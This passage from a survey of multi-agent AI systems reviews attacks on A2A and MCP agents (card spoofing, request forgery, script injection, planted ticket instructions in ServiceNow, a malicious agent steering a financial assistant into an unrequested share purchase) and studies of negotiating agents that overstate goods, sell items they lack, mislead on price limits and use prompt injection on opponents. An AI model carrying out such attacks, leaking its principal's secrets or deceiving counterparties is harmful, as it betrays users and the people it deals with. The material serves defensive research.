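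### Six attacks on A2A's demonstration agents

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested what hostile participants can do to a group of agents connected by A2A. It used the sample system that the A2A project publishes for developers, in which a host agent passes parts of a user's request to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and Agent Cards.

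| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes ten near-copies of an honest agent's card | The model fails to pick out the honest card | 82% |
| Capability cloaking | Registers an agent that does things its card does not mention | The system fails to notice | 100% |
| Cycle overflow | Sends a request that makes agents pass a task round in circles | No final answer arrives | 100% |
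| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that wait for further input, and never supplies it | The stalled tasks disrupt the service | 100% |
| Request forgery | Sends a link that points into a remote agent's private network | The agent fetches the data and returns it | 100% |
| Script injection | Returns a document that contains active code | The document reaches the client with the code in place | 100% |

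The rates hardly differed between the three domains. The figure for card spoofing is an average over several models, of which Grok 4 did best. A random choice among eleven cards would be wrong 91% of the time, so the models were only slightly better than chance at telling the original from its copies.

Some of the other results are less dramatic than they sound. Script injection counted as a success when the document arrived, whether or not a browser then ran the code. The uniform 100% success rate on demonstration code mostly means that the code has no checks at these points. But developers do build on such samples, and the attacks also worked on systems that used the LangGraph toolkit or the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Card spoofing succeeded 98% of the time on ANP, whose cryptographic identifiers let a grower prove its identity but don't help the buyer determine which of eleven similar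 growers it meant to call.

Li and colleagues measured lost usefulness by giving the system the same harmless tasks with and without a cloaked agent among the remote agents. The cloaked agent lowered the system's score from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. A principal might notice that the work had got worse, but would not be able to tell from the cards which agent was responsible.

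In request forgery and script injection, the host agent forwards a link or document that is harmless to itself but harms whoever receives it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that a host check whether what it forwards could harm the other agents or the user, as well as checking for direct threats to itself.

### Instructions between a question and its answer

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit the questions that A2A lets a remote agent ask during a task. In both demonstrations, a user's financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news.

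In one demonstration, the research assistant asked innocent-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its whole conversation with the user. In the other demonstration, the research assistant's follow-up messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The research assistant then delivered the news summary as requested. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the summary.

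Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It considered any protocol vulnerable if agents remember earlier messages and trust each other by default. It thought MCP was less exposed because MCP servers usually answer isolated calls by running fixed programs. The difference may be smaller than this implies, because an MCP server can answer a call with a question of its own, and *TrustShiftProbe* suggests that a server's harmless replies could accumulate in the model's context and earn the server trust that it later abuses.

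A counterpart can also claim a permission that nobody gave. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports an experiment in which a remote agent's output said either that an operation was already approved or that approval was still pending. In 319 usable trials, Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 never tried to use a tool that would change anything, whichever message they received. Mahapatra does not treat this as evidence of resistance, since the task may have given the models too little reason to act. The claim of approval did have some effect on Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped without using any tool in 95% of trials when the message said approval was pending, but in only 25% when it said approval had been given. In the other trials, it used a read-only tool.

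### Trust inside one organisation

Agents that work for the same company can be at risk when they trust each other, even though they have no conflict of interest. Text from outsiders also reaches these agents, and one agent may pass an outsider's request to another as if it came from the company.

In November 2025, the software security company AppOmni described a case of this in ServiceNow, a platform for handling support requests and other office work. Aaron Costello of AppOmni created a user account that could file support tickets but not read other people's, and he planted instructions in the text of a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to deal with that ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's, where his account could read them. Both agents had the administrator's permissions because the administrator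 had started the task. The attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. By default, agents deployed in the same place join one team and can find each other. AppOmni and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such attacks, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the urgency. There is less reason to doubt their demonstrations, because both companies describe them in detail.

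*Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes a wider version of the problem, in which an attacker who gets in through one protocol can exploit the trust between protocols to reach capabilities available only through another. This is possible because companies run MCP, A2A and other protocols side by side, although the designers of each assumed it would operate alone.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same type of flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server fetched data from addresses supplied by an agent, without properly checking where they led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore make the server contact systems inside the organisation. By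 Mohiuddin's account, one JPMorgan tool checked addresses against an approved list, while a similar tool fetched data from any address the caller supplied.

All five organisations have fixed their servers. Much of the detail depends on Mohiuddin's account, but NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, includes Google's own description of its flaw. Google confirms there that a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw, and rates its severity 8.0 out of 10.

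### Which facts a buyer's agent should give away

A grower's agent may be able to learn a buyer's secrets just by asking the buyer's agent, without tricking it into doing anything. FIPA left agents with secrets to protect outside the scope of its standard, but every trading agent has them. The buyer's agent can't avoid the problem by withholding everything, because it has to reveal some information to order plums.

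*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) divides a user's information by how it relates to the task. The table applies this division to the plum sale.

| Information | Examples | What the buyer's agent should tell the grower |
|---|---|---|
| Related and useful | The order, the quality required, the delivery date | The requirement, without the reasons behind it |
| Related but private | The ceiling of 10, the resale price, how soon stock will run out | Nothing |
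| Unrelated | Staff pay, a manager's medical appointments | Nothing |

An agent needs to be most careful when it shares useful facts, because the details it adds can reveal its principal's secrets. The grower needs to know that the plums must arrive by day 5. If the buyer's agent adds that the shelves will be empty on day 6, the grower also learns that the buyer cannot wait for a better price.

A secret can also leak in pieces. Suppose the buyer resells plums at 14 a box and spends 4 a box on transport and staff. A grower that asks about shop prices in one message and handling costs in another can subtract to find the ceiling of 10, which the agent never stated.

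In bargaining, it can also be hard to separate the facts an agent should share from those it should keep private. If another grower has offered plums at 7, the buyer's agent benefits from mentioning it. But if the agent mentions every good offer, the grower it is bargaining with can infer from its silence that it has none. To prevent that inference, the agent sometimes has to leave a good offer unmentioned.

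### How often agents leak

In ConVerse, a language model acts as the assistant of one of 12 invented users and plans a trip, a house purchase or a set of insurance policies. It can look through the user's emails, calendar and financial records, and it negotiates with a service provider's agent that can draw on 864 prepared attacks. In 611 of them, the provider's agent asks for private information. In the other 253, it tries to get the assistant to do something the user would not want, such as cancel an appointment or buy an unnecessary extra. The provider's agent gives a plausible reason each time.

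The table shows the results for travel planning. The last column comes from the tests on private information.

| Model | Attempts that obtained private information | Attempts that produced an unwanted action or choice | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
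| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The three models that leaked least also completed the least, so they may have leaked less partly because they did less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that testers of web-browsing agents reached a similar conclusion, calling the pattern "security by incompetence". But Claude Sonnet 4 did not fit this pattern. It completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5, with 33 percentage points fewer leaks and 51 points fewer unwanted actions.

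Claude Sonnet 4 was worst at handling useful facts that it should have shared only in general terms. In real estate and insurance, it revealed the private details behind these facts in 91% to 94% of attempts, compared with 78% to 83% for related but private facts and 58% to 72% for unrelated ones. A buyer's agent that did the same would reveal exactly why it needed the plums by day 5.

A seller might care more about selling extra services. Across the three domains, GPT-5 included services that the provider had pushed on it in 48% to 66% of attempts. Attacks typically came in the second or third turn, once the agents had begun to cooperate, and often appealed to something like "standard protocol". The assistants had no trusted source for checking such claims.

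All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. Mahapatra's main experiment, on the same four newer models, applied much less pressure and produced far fewer leaks. In each trial, a model read a customer's record through MCP and then either sent a message to a remote A2A agent or stopped. A policy prohibited it from sending sensitive content without authorisation. The record began with a label marking it as confidential or as fine to share, or had no label. Every version contained the same private values. The table counts the trials, out of 40, in which the message included at least one of these values word for word.

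| Model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

The models leaked so little from unlabelled records that the experiment cannot show whether a confidential label helps. The public label had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because the model rarely sent any message when the label was absent. Relying on the label is sensible if the principal wrote it, but it is only a line of text, so the principal also has to control who can edit the record. The counts leave out paraphrases, so a model that revealed the substance of a record in its own words would have scored zero.

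### Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tested attacks more often than defences. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, identifies 44 works that mainly evaluate security. Of these, 42 test an attack or a failure, and only 16 of the 42 also test a defence. Most tests are also short. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) classes both ConVerse and A2ASecBench as limited to a fixed number of steps, and offers longer tasks for tracing an attack from the first message to its final consequences.

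One defence is a filter that looks for suspicious messages. Li and colleagues added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used product, to the A2A demonstration system and repeated four of their attacks that had previously succeeded every time.

| Attack | Success rate with the filter |
|---|---|
| Request forgery | 23% to 48% |
| Cycle overflow | 66% to 73% |
| Half-open task flooding | 85% to 91% |
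| Script injection | 91% to 94% |

The filter did best against request forgery because a link to an internal address is easy to recognise. It sat between the user and the system, so it did not check what the agents sent each other. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) instead protects the conversation between agents, and evaluates that protection with ConVerse.

Unit 42 suggests that the client's software compare each message with the user's original request and end the conversation if it strays too far. This should catch a share purchase in the middle of a request for news. It would help much less in the plum sale, where a question about the buyer's budget is on topic.

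A filter also does harm if it blocks honest messages. AgentDojo, a 2024 test of prompt injection, helps show how much of this harm is tolerable because it measures usefulness as well as security. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that GPT-4o completed 69% of its ordinary tasks without attacks and 50% under attack. A filter that made it fail 19 more tasks in every hundred would reduce its usefulness as much as the attacks did.

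A more thorough defence is to keep the grower's prose away from the model that holds the buyer's secrets and tools. The two agents could agree to exchange only forms:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Act | Call for offers, offer, accept, reject |
| Boxes | A whole number |
| Price per box | A number |
| Grade | Sound, mixed, for jam |
| Delivery day | A date |

An ordinary program would reject anything else before the model read it. The grower's agent would have nowhere to write an instruction, and the buyer's agent would have nowhere to mention its resale price. A2A can carry such forms as structured data.

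This restores much of KQML and FIPA-ACL. Each message again names the act it performs, its content comes from a defined vocabulary, and a program can work out which replies make sense. Like those languages, the form cannot stop anyone from lying, and the buyer's agent can still reveal its ceiling by entering 10 as the price.

The form limits what the two sides can say. The buyer cannot ask whether the plums will keep for a week, and the grower cannot suggest half the boxes now and half on Monday. A buyer that trades only in five fields hardly needs a language model. One compromise is to have a model with no secrets and no tools read the grower's prose and fill in the form, while a second model reads only the form and does the bargaining. If the prose misleads the first model, the worst result is a wrong value in a field. Questions that don't fit the form still go unanswered unless a person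 deals with them.

Limits on access work even when an attack deceives the model. Google repaired its server with lists of permitted and forbidden addresses, which the program enforces whatever a message contains. Costello recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and having a person review any action that changes records or sends email. Unit 42 adds that the request for approval should appear outside the chat, where the model cannot influence its wording. These reviews take up people's time, and a buyer who has to approve every message would save little by having an agent negotiate.

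The buyer can also hide its ceiling from its own agent. A small program could store the ceiling of 10 and tell the bargaining model only whether a given price is acceptable. If the grower persuades the model to keep checking prices and pass on the answers, each answer halves the range in which the ceiling could lie. A grower that knows only that the ceiling is between 4 and 12 could try 8, 10 and 11, get two acceptances and a refusal, and conclude that the ceiling is at least 10 and below 11. The program would leak less if it answered only once, about a firm offer that the model was about to accept. But the model would then have to bargain without information on how high it could go. It might walk away from a price of 9, which would cost its principal a gain of 50.

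## How language-model agents bargain for rival principals

An agent bargaining for a principal can fail by getting a poor price, even if it keeps the principal's secrets, or by lying to get a good one. Researchers have looked for both failures by giving language models opposing goals in a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulation in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) study one pair of agents at a time.

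Newer models have since replaced most of those in the four studies, but two studies from late 2026 are more up to date. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market, and *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varies how much agents know about each other's values.

| Study | What the agents traded | Models | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Restaurant meals and contractors' services | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, three small open models | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, five runs per experiment |
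| Vaccaro and colleagues | A chair, a tenancy and a job | GPT-4o-mini | About 120,000 negotiations |
| Zhu and colleagues | Electronics, vehicles and homes | Nine, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 50 products at five budgets for each of 81 pairings |
| Anthropic | Employees' belongings | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Four runs with 782 deals in all |
| Wang and colleagues | Second-hand goods | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 runs of seven simulated days |
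| Erdogan and colleagues | Abstract goods with known values | Ten, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | 90 exchanges, 90 price negotiations and 30 auctions per model at each level of information |

### How often agents make false claims

The clearest count of false claims comes from BazaarBench, because the platform recorded each item's owner and condition. After 100 agents had traded for 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market, used the model being tested to run 20 of the agents, and let trading continue for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. A second version added sales targets and deadlines. A third told the agents to get money out of other traders, for example by overstating an item's condition. The table shows the share of the tested sellers' deals that both sides confirmed as complete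 even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, the sellers rarely lied about an item's condition, attempting it nine times in 15 runs. Most of the bad deals seem to have come from sellers promising one item to several buyers, which is easy to do by accident because the platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. The agents attempted this 71 times, and it may sometimes have been deliberate, since they considered it in their recorded reasoning in 52 cases. The attempts rose to 107 when the agents had sales targets and deadlines, although they were not instructed to break the rules.

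When instructed to exploit others, the agents made more than 1,000 attempts to overstate an item's condition, 677 of them by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 considered doing so 1,025 times in its reasoning, so there is little doubt that this was deliberate. GPT-5.5 made only three such attempts. GPT-5.4-mini's steady figure is less reassuring, since it listed 22 items it did not own under either set of instructions.

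Dishonest instructions raised average earnings from $20 to $33 a week per tested agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse it. The averages fell to $17.65 without dishonest instructions and $18.18 with them, so inspection would remove almost all of the gain from cheating.

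Agents mislead each other about price limits more readily. The haggling models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested mostly avoided outright lies, but one Claude Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum price about $1 above its true one. Misleading the other side did not get agents a better deal. With all five models, the agent that knew both sides' limits got the smaller share of the gains. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 59% of the available gain with GPT-5.5 and 69% with Claude Opus 4.7. The informed agents were willing to mislead but bad at using what they knew. They opened with gentler offers and conceded more, while the uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials.

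Training may remove that weakness. After training purely to increase its own profit, a small model, Qwen3-8B, got better prices. It also became less honest, by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4, although nothing in the training rewarded lying. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so its buyers lost money. This evidence comes from a single small model, but companies that sell negotiating agents have an obvious reason to train them in the same way.

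Agents sometimes make false statements that serve no purpose. In Anthropic's trial, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the role of a person chatting online.

### Whether the stronger model wins

For the trial, 69 employees told Claude in interviews of under ten minutes what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded on the messaging platform Slack without consulting them again. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods from one all-Opus run, which had produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

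For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

The employees did not seem to notice the price gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They could see the results of all four runs when they made this comparison, while a real customer would see only one set and have even less information to judge by. Anthropic profits when customers choose its more expensive model, but it assigned the models at random, which makes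 the price gap hard to dismiss.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between older models. Buyers knew a product's retail price and their own budget, and sellers also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself. As sellers, the same three took in 7% to 14% less. A lower price reduces the seller's profit by the same amount, so on the plum order, at 8 a box, a weak agent would cost the grower 28 to 57 of its gain of 100. These percentages are based on only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes probably dominate the result.

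Newer models still differ in bargaining skill. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated online business for a year and bought stock from suppliers that followed fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. But these suppliers may not exploit a weak buyer as a strong model would, so the test does not measure how much a principal would lose by sending Kimi to bargain with Opus.

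Better instructions can also give one side an advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 people write prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but got less from each one, while those with dominant prompts got more when they did reach a deal. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Opposing agents rated it among the least satisfying 4% to deal with. The overall winner planned at length before each negotiation and kept its plans secret from the other side. It reached agreement 81% of the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

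In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had started with higher asking prices. The two results are compatible, since the contestants had spent days testing whole strategies, while the employees had only described a style in a short interview. With 69 people, a modest effect could also easily have gone undetected.

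### First offers and false advertising

Every model in Magentic Marketplace strongly favoured the first offer it received. Customers' agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions, without waiting to compare. GPT-4.1 was the most open to later offers, but it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A buyer's agent with this habit might accept a price of 9 from one grower seconds before another offered 7. That would cost its principal an extra 100 on the order and give growers more reason to invest in faster software than in better plums.

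Accepting the first adequate offer is reasonable when delay is harmful or the offers are similar. But these agents also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. Even though no one deceived the agents, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

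The problem appears to persist. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of AI shopping agents, reports a strong bias towards the first option. *PriceBench* (2026) tests models for the first-proposal effect, and a model has to pass before researchers can measure its preferences.

Resisting false claims is a separate skill from waiting for a second offer. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the worst at waiting, was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the strongest hidden instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were far more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

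Agents can also challenge misleading claims in conversation. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 called its counter-offer "more balanced", although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal. In another, GPT-5.1 told a Gemini agent that no trade could benefit them both. Gemini disagreed and secured the best exchange available. GPT-5.1 may have bluffed or miscalculated. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such claims succeed.

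### Agents that lose their principals' money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, notes that an agent can fail its principal by giving value to the other side or by destroying it, for instance through delay. An agent can also accept a deal worse than no deal. Zhu and colleagues found all three failures. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the stronger models stayed below 3%. Some weaker buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had stated its lowest price.

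Generous budgets also led some buyers to pay above the retail price, often because the seller asked for their budget early on and they revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid above retail. Even so, across all nine models, buyers with large budgets tended to settle for smaller discounts, and the gap between the best and worst budget levels was nearly nine percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with little money can complete a purchase only at a large discount. If the budget itself causes the rest, the plum buyer would do better to give its agent a ceiling of 9 instead of 10, though it might miss a deal at 9.50.

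Newer models still make some of these mistakes. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of cases when it was told only its own limit. The rate fell to 5.6% when it was also told whether a profitable price existed, and to zero when it was told both sides' limits. It always had its own limit, which was enough to reject those offers, so the errors came from its reasoning.

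Some models did worse with more information. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, researchers first told the agents only how the traders ranked by value and cost, then gave them the exact figures. With the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers typically offered less, so worthwhile sales fell through. Complete honesty would not have prevented this, because it could happen without anyone lying. Claude Opus 5.5's agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains with rankings and 64.1% with exact figures, while Grok 4.7's dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%.

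When two Grok 4.7 agents had access to each other's limits and could exchange six messages, the seller took 98.7% of the gain from the sale if it spoke first and 17.4% if the buyer did. Either principal would have lost most of that gain if its agent had spoken second.

The objective a principal sets can also cause losses. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* reports that sellers told to value efficiency often traded at a loss, although they could have broken even by staying out of the market. A completed deal is therefore weak evidence that an agent has done its job, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) also argues. In Anthropic's trial, for example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

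### Where deception appears in free text

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examines how agents word their deceptions. The agents, all running on Llama 3.2, played 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to finish tasks while hidden impostors try to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who is responsible and vote on whom to eject. Another model, Gemini, classified 34,882 of the agents' statements using speech act theory, which also underlies KQML and FIPA-ACL.

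About 98% of the statements were directives, such as a suggestion that everyone check a certain room. Assertions made up 1.7% of the impostors' statements and 0.5% of the crewmates'. Of the statements that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations (vague or evasive remarks) and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no form of deception reliably helped the impostors win.

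This pattern would be hard to handle with a standard that regulates assertions. FIPA-ACL requires an agent to believe the content of an *inform*, but not of a *request*. A grower's agent that writes "order today, while the plums are at their best" is making a request, yet it misleads the buyer if the plums are bruised. A marketplace that fined agents for false *inform* messages would miss this message. It would also struggle with equivocation, because no inspection can show that "most buyers have been happy with this crop" is false.

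The 98% figure is doubtful, however. Gemini classified the statements three times and labeled only 40.9% of them the same way each time, which is hard to reconcile with one category containing nearly all of them. Each statement also received just one label, so an assertion within a suggestion was not counted. The labels for types of deception were more consistent, at 87.2%. But Llama 3.2 is an old model, and players accused of murder have more reason to be vague than a grower who has to quote a price.

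### How much depends on the rules of the market

These experiments test the agents more than the protocols that connect them. Anthropic's agents wrote to each other on Slack without a fixed negotiation protocol. Bansal and colleagues designed a protocol with five actions: searching, sending text, proposing an order, paying and receiving messages. Running the same agents over A2A would probably not have made them more patient or honest, since A2A has no rules about either.

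Different rules could still prevent some of the failures. If the platform in BazaarBench had reserved each item for the first buyer whose offer the seller accepted, sellers could not have promised it to several buyers. A bidding deadline, as in the Contract Net, would make the preference for early offers matter less. A buyer's software could impose one by holding back all the growers' offers until noon. It would also have to shuffle them or sort them by price, because a model may favour whichever offer it reads first.

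Fixed vocabularies help in a more limited way, by making false claims easier to detect. BazaarBench's sellers had to choose an item's condition from a set of grades, such as "good" or "like new", so the researchers could check each grade against the platform's records. GPT-5.4 still overstated grades hundreds of times.

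## Signed identity, delegated authority and penalties for false claims

A buyer who catches a false claim about plums still has to find out who made it, and the seller will lie again if it faces no penalty. Digital signatures can show which key was used to sign a statement and what a principal authorized its agent to buy. A seller that lies can lose a deposit, damage its reputation or face legal penalties, but only if someone discovers the lie.

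### Signing an Agent Card

A2A specifies how a provider can sign its Agent Card and how a client checks the signature. The provider signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

1. The grower's software puts the card into a standard form. Two programs may write the same card with different spacing or in a different order, and a signature covers the exact characters. The standard form sorts the fields alphabetically, removes unnecessary spaces and drops most fields that hold only a default value.
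2. The software writes a short header with the signing method and the name of the key. The header can also include a web address for the public key.
3. It computes a signature from the header, the card and the private key, and attaches the result to the card.
4. The buyer's client downloads the card and gets the public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys.
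5. The client sets the signature aside, puts the rest of the card into the standard form again and checks the two against each other. If anyone has changed a letter of the description, the check fails.

This can stop attacks such as shadowing, which Ghumare describes as copying a trusted card and changing only the address where clients send their requests. An encrypted web connection already protects a card on its way from the grower's website. But AG2's *Card Signing* explains that a signature travels with the card, so a client can still check the card after storing it or receiving it through a registry.

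A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true.

The signature also doesn't show who holds the key. An impostor can copy the grower's card, sign the copy with its own key, and put the address of the matching public key in the header. A client that fetches the key from that address will find that the signature is valid. To catch the impostor, the client must already know which key belongs to the grower, for example from an earlier order. Even then, as Ghumare points out, the client must decide separately whether to do business with the key's owner.

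A third party can vouch for the grower. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, wraps an Agent Card in a signed credential called a badge, which shows who issued it. A growers' association could issue similar credentials to members that pass an inspection. The buyer would still have to trust the association, and a credential issued in June is weak evidence about plums picked in September.

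### Who is asking, two agents later

The grower's agent must also check whether the sender of a request is entitled to make it. On the web, a client usually shows this with an access token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do and for how long.

Suppose Alex, a manager at the buyer's company, tells the buyer's agent to have the plums collected. The buyer's agent asks a haulier's agent, which asks the grower's agent to release 50 boxes. Each agent logs in with its own credentials, so the grower's agent sees only the haulier's and cannot tell whether anyone at the buyer's company approved the collection. A dishonest haulier could send the same request to steal the plums.

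A user's identity can get lost the first time one agent passes a question to another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company, that passes some questions to other agents through A2A. The right answer can depend on who is asking, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently. A2A has no dedicated place for the user's identity, and without it the remote agent answers as if the question came from a general service account. Eon's engineers therefore put the user's name in the identifier that groups related messages. This works because Eon controls both agents, but a rival could put any name there.

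A signed token would be harder to fake. AGNTCY gives an example of one that records the whole chain, which in the plum sale might contain the following:

| Part of the token | Value |
|---|---|
| Person whose authority the agents are using | Alex |
| Agent making the request | The haulier's agent |
| Agent it is acting for | The buyer's agent |
| Task | The number of this order |
| Permitted action | Collect 50 boxes of plums |
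| Expiry | This evening |
| Proof of ownership | A key that only the haulier's agent holds |

The haulier could not add Alex's name to such a token, because the issuing server would have signed its contents. The grower would still have to trust that server.

AGNTCY offers this token only as an illustration and does not issue it. Its current service enforces standing permissions, under which an administrator lists the tools an agent may use and marks those that need approval. An agent with standing permission to order fruit could order plums for Alex today and order more tomorrow without anyone having asked.

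Even with a valid token, it is hard to check at an A2A boundary whether the token covers the request. An MCP request names the tool it calls, so a program can compare the name with a list of permitted tools, but an agent that receives an A2A message has to infer from the text what the sender wants. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which callers declare the operation, and a declaration can only narrow what the caller is already allowed to do. Without that restriction, the haulier could gain the right to collect plums simply by declaring it.

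### The plum order under a mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records authority in mandates, which are signed statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had three mandates, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one specific order.

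AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* works through the purchase of a pair of shoes. Adapted to the plums, with Alex absent when the agent pays, the process would go like this:

1. The agent tells Alex what it understands the task to be: 50 boxes of sound plums, from any of three named growers, for no more than 500. Alex approves on a screen run by an ordinary program. AP2 does not let a language model control this screen.
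2. The program signs an open Checkout Mandate with the item, the quantity and the three growers, and an open Payment Mandate with the limit of 500. Both include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them, and both should expire soon.
3. The agent bargains with one of the growers and they settle on 8 a box. The grower signs a checkout for 50 boxes at a total of 400.
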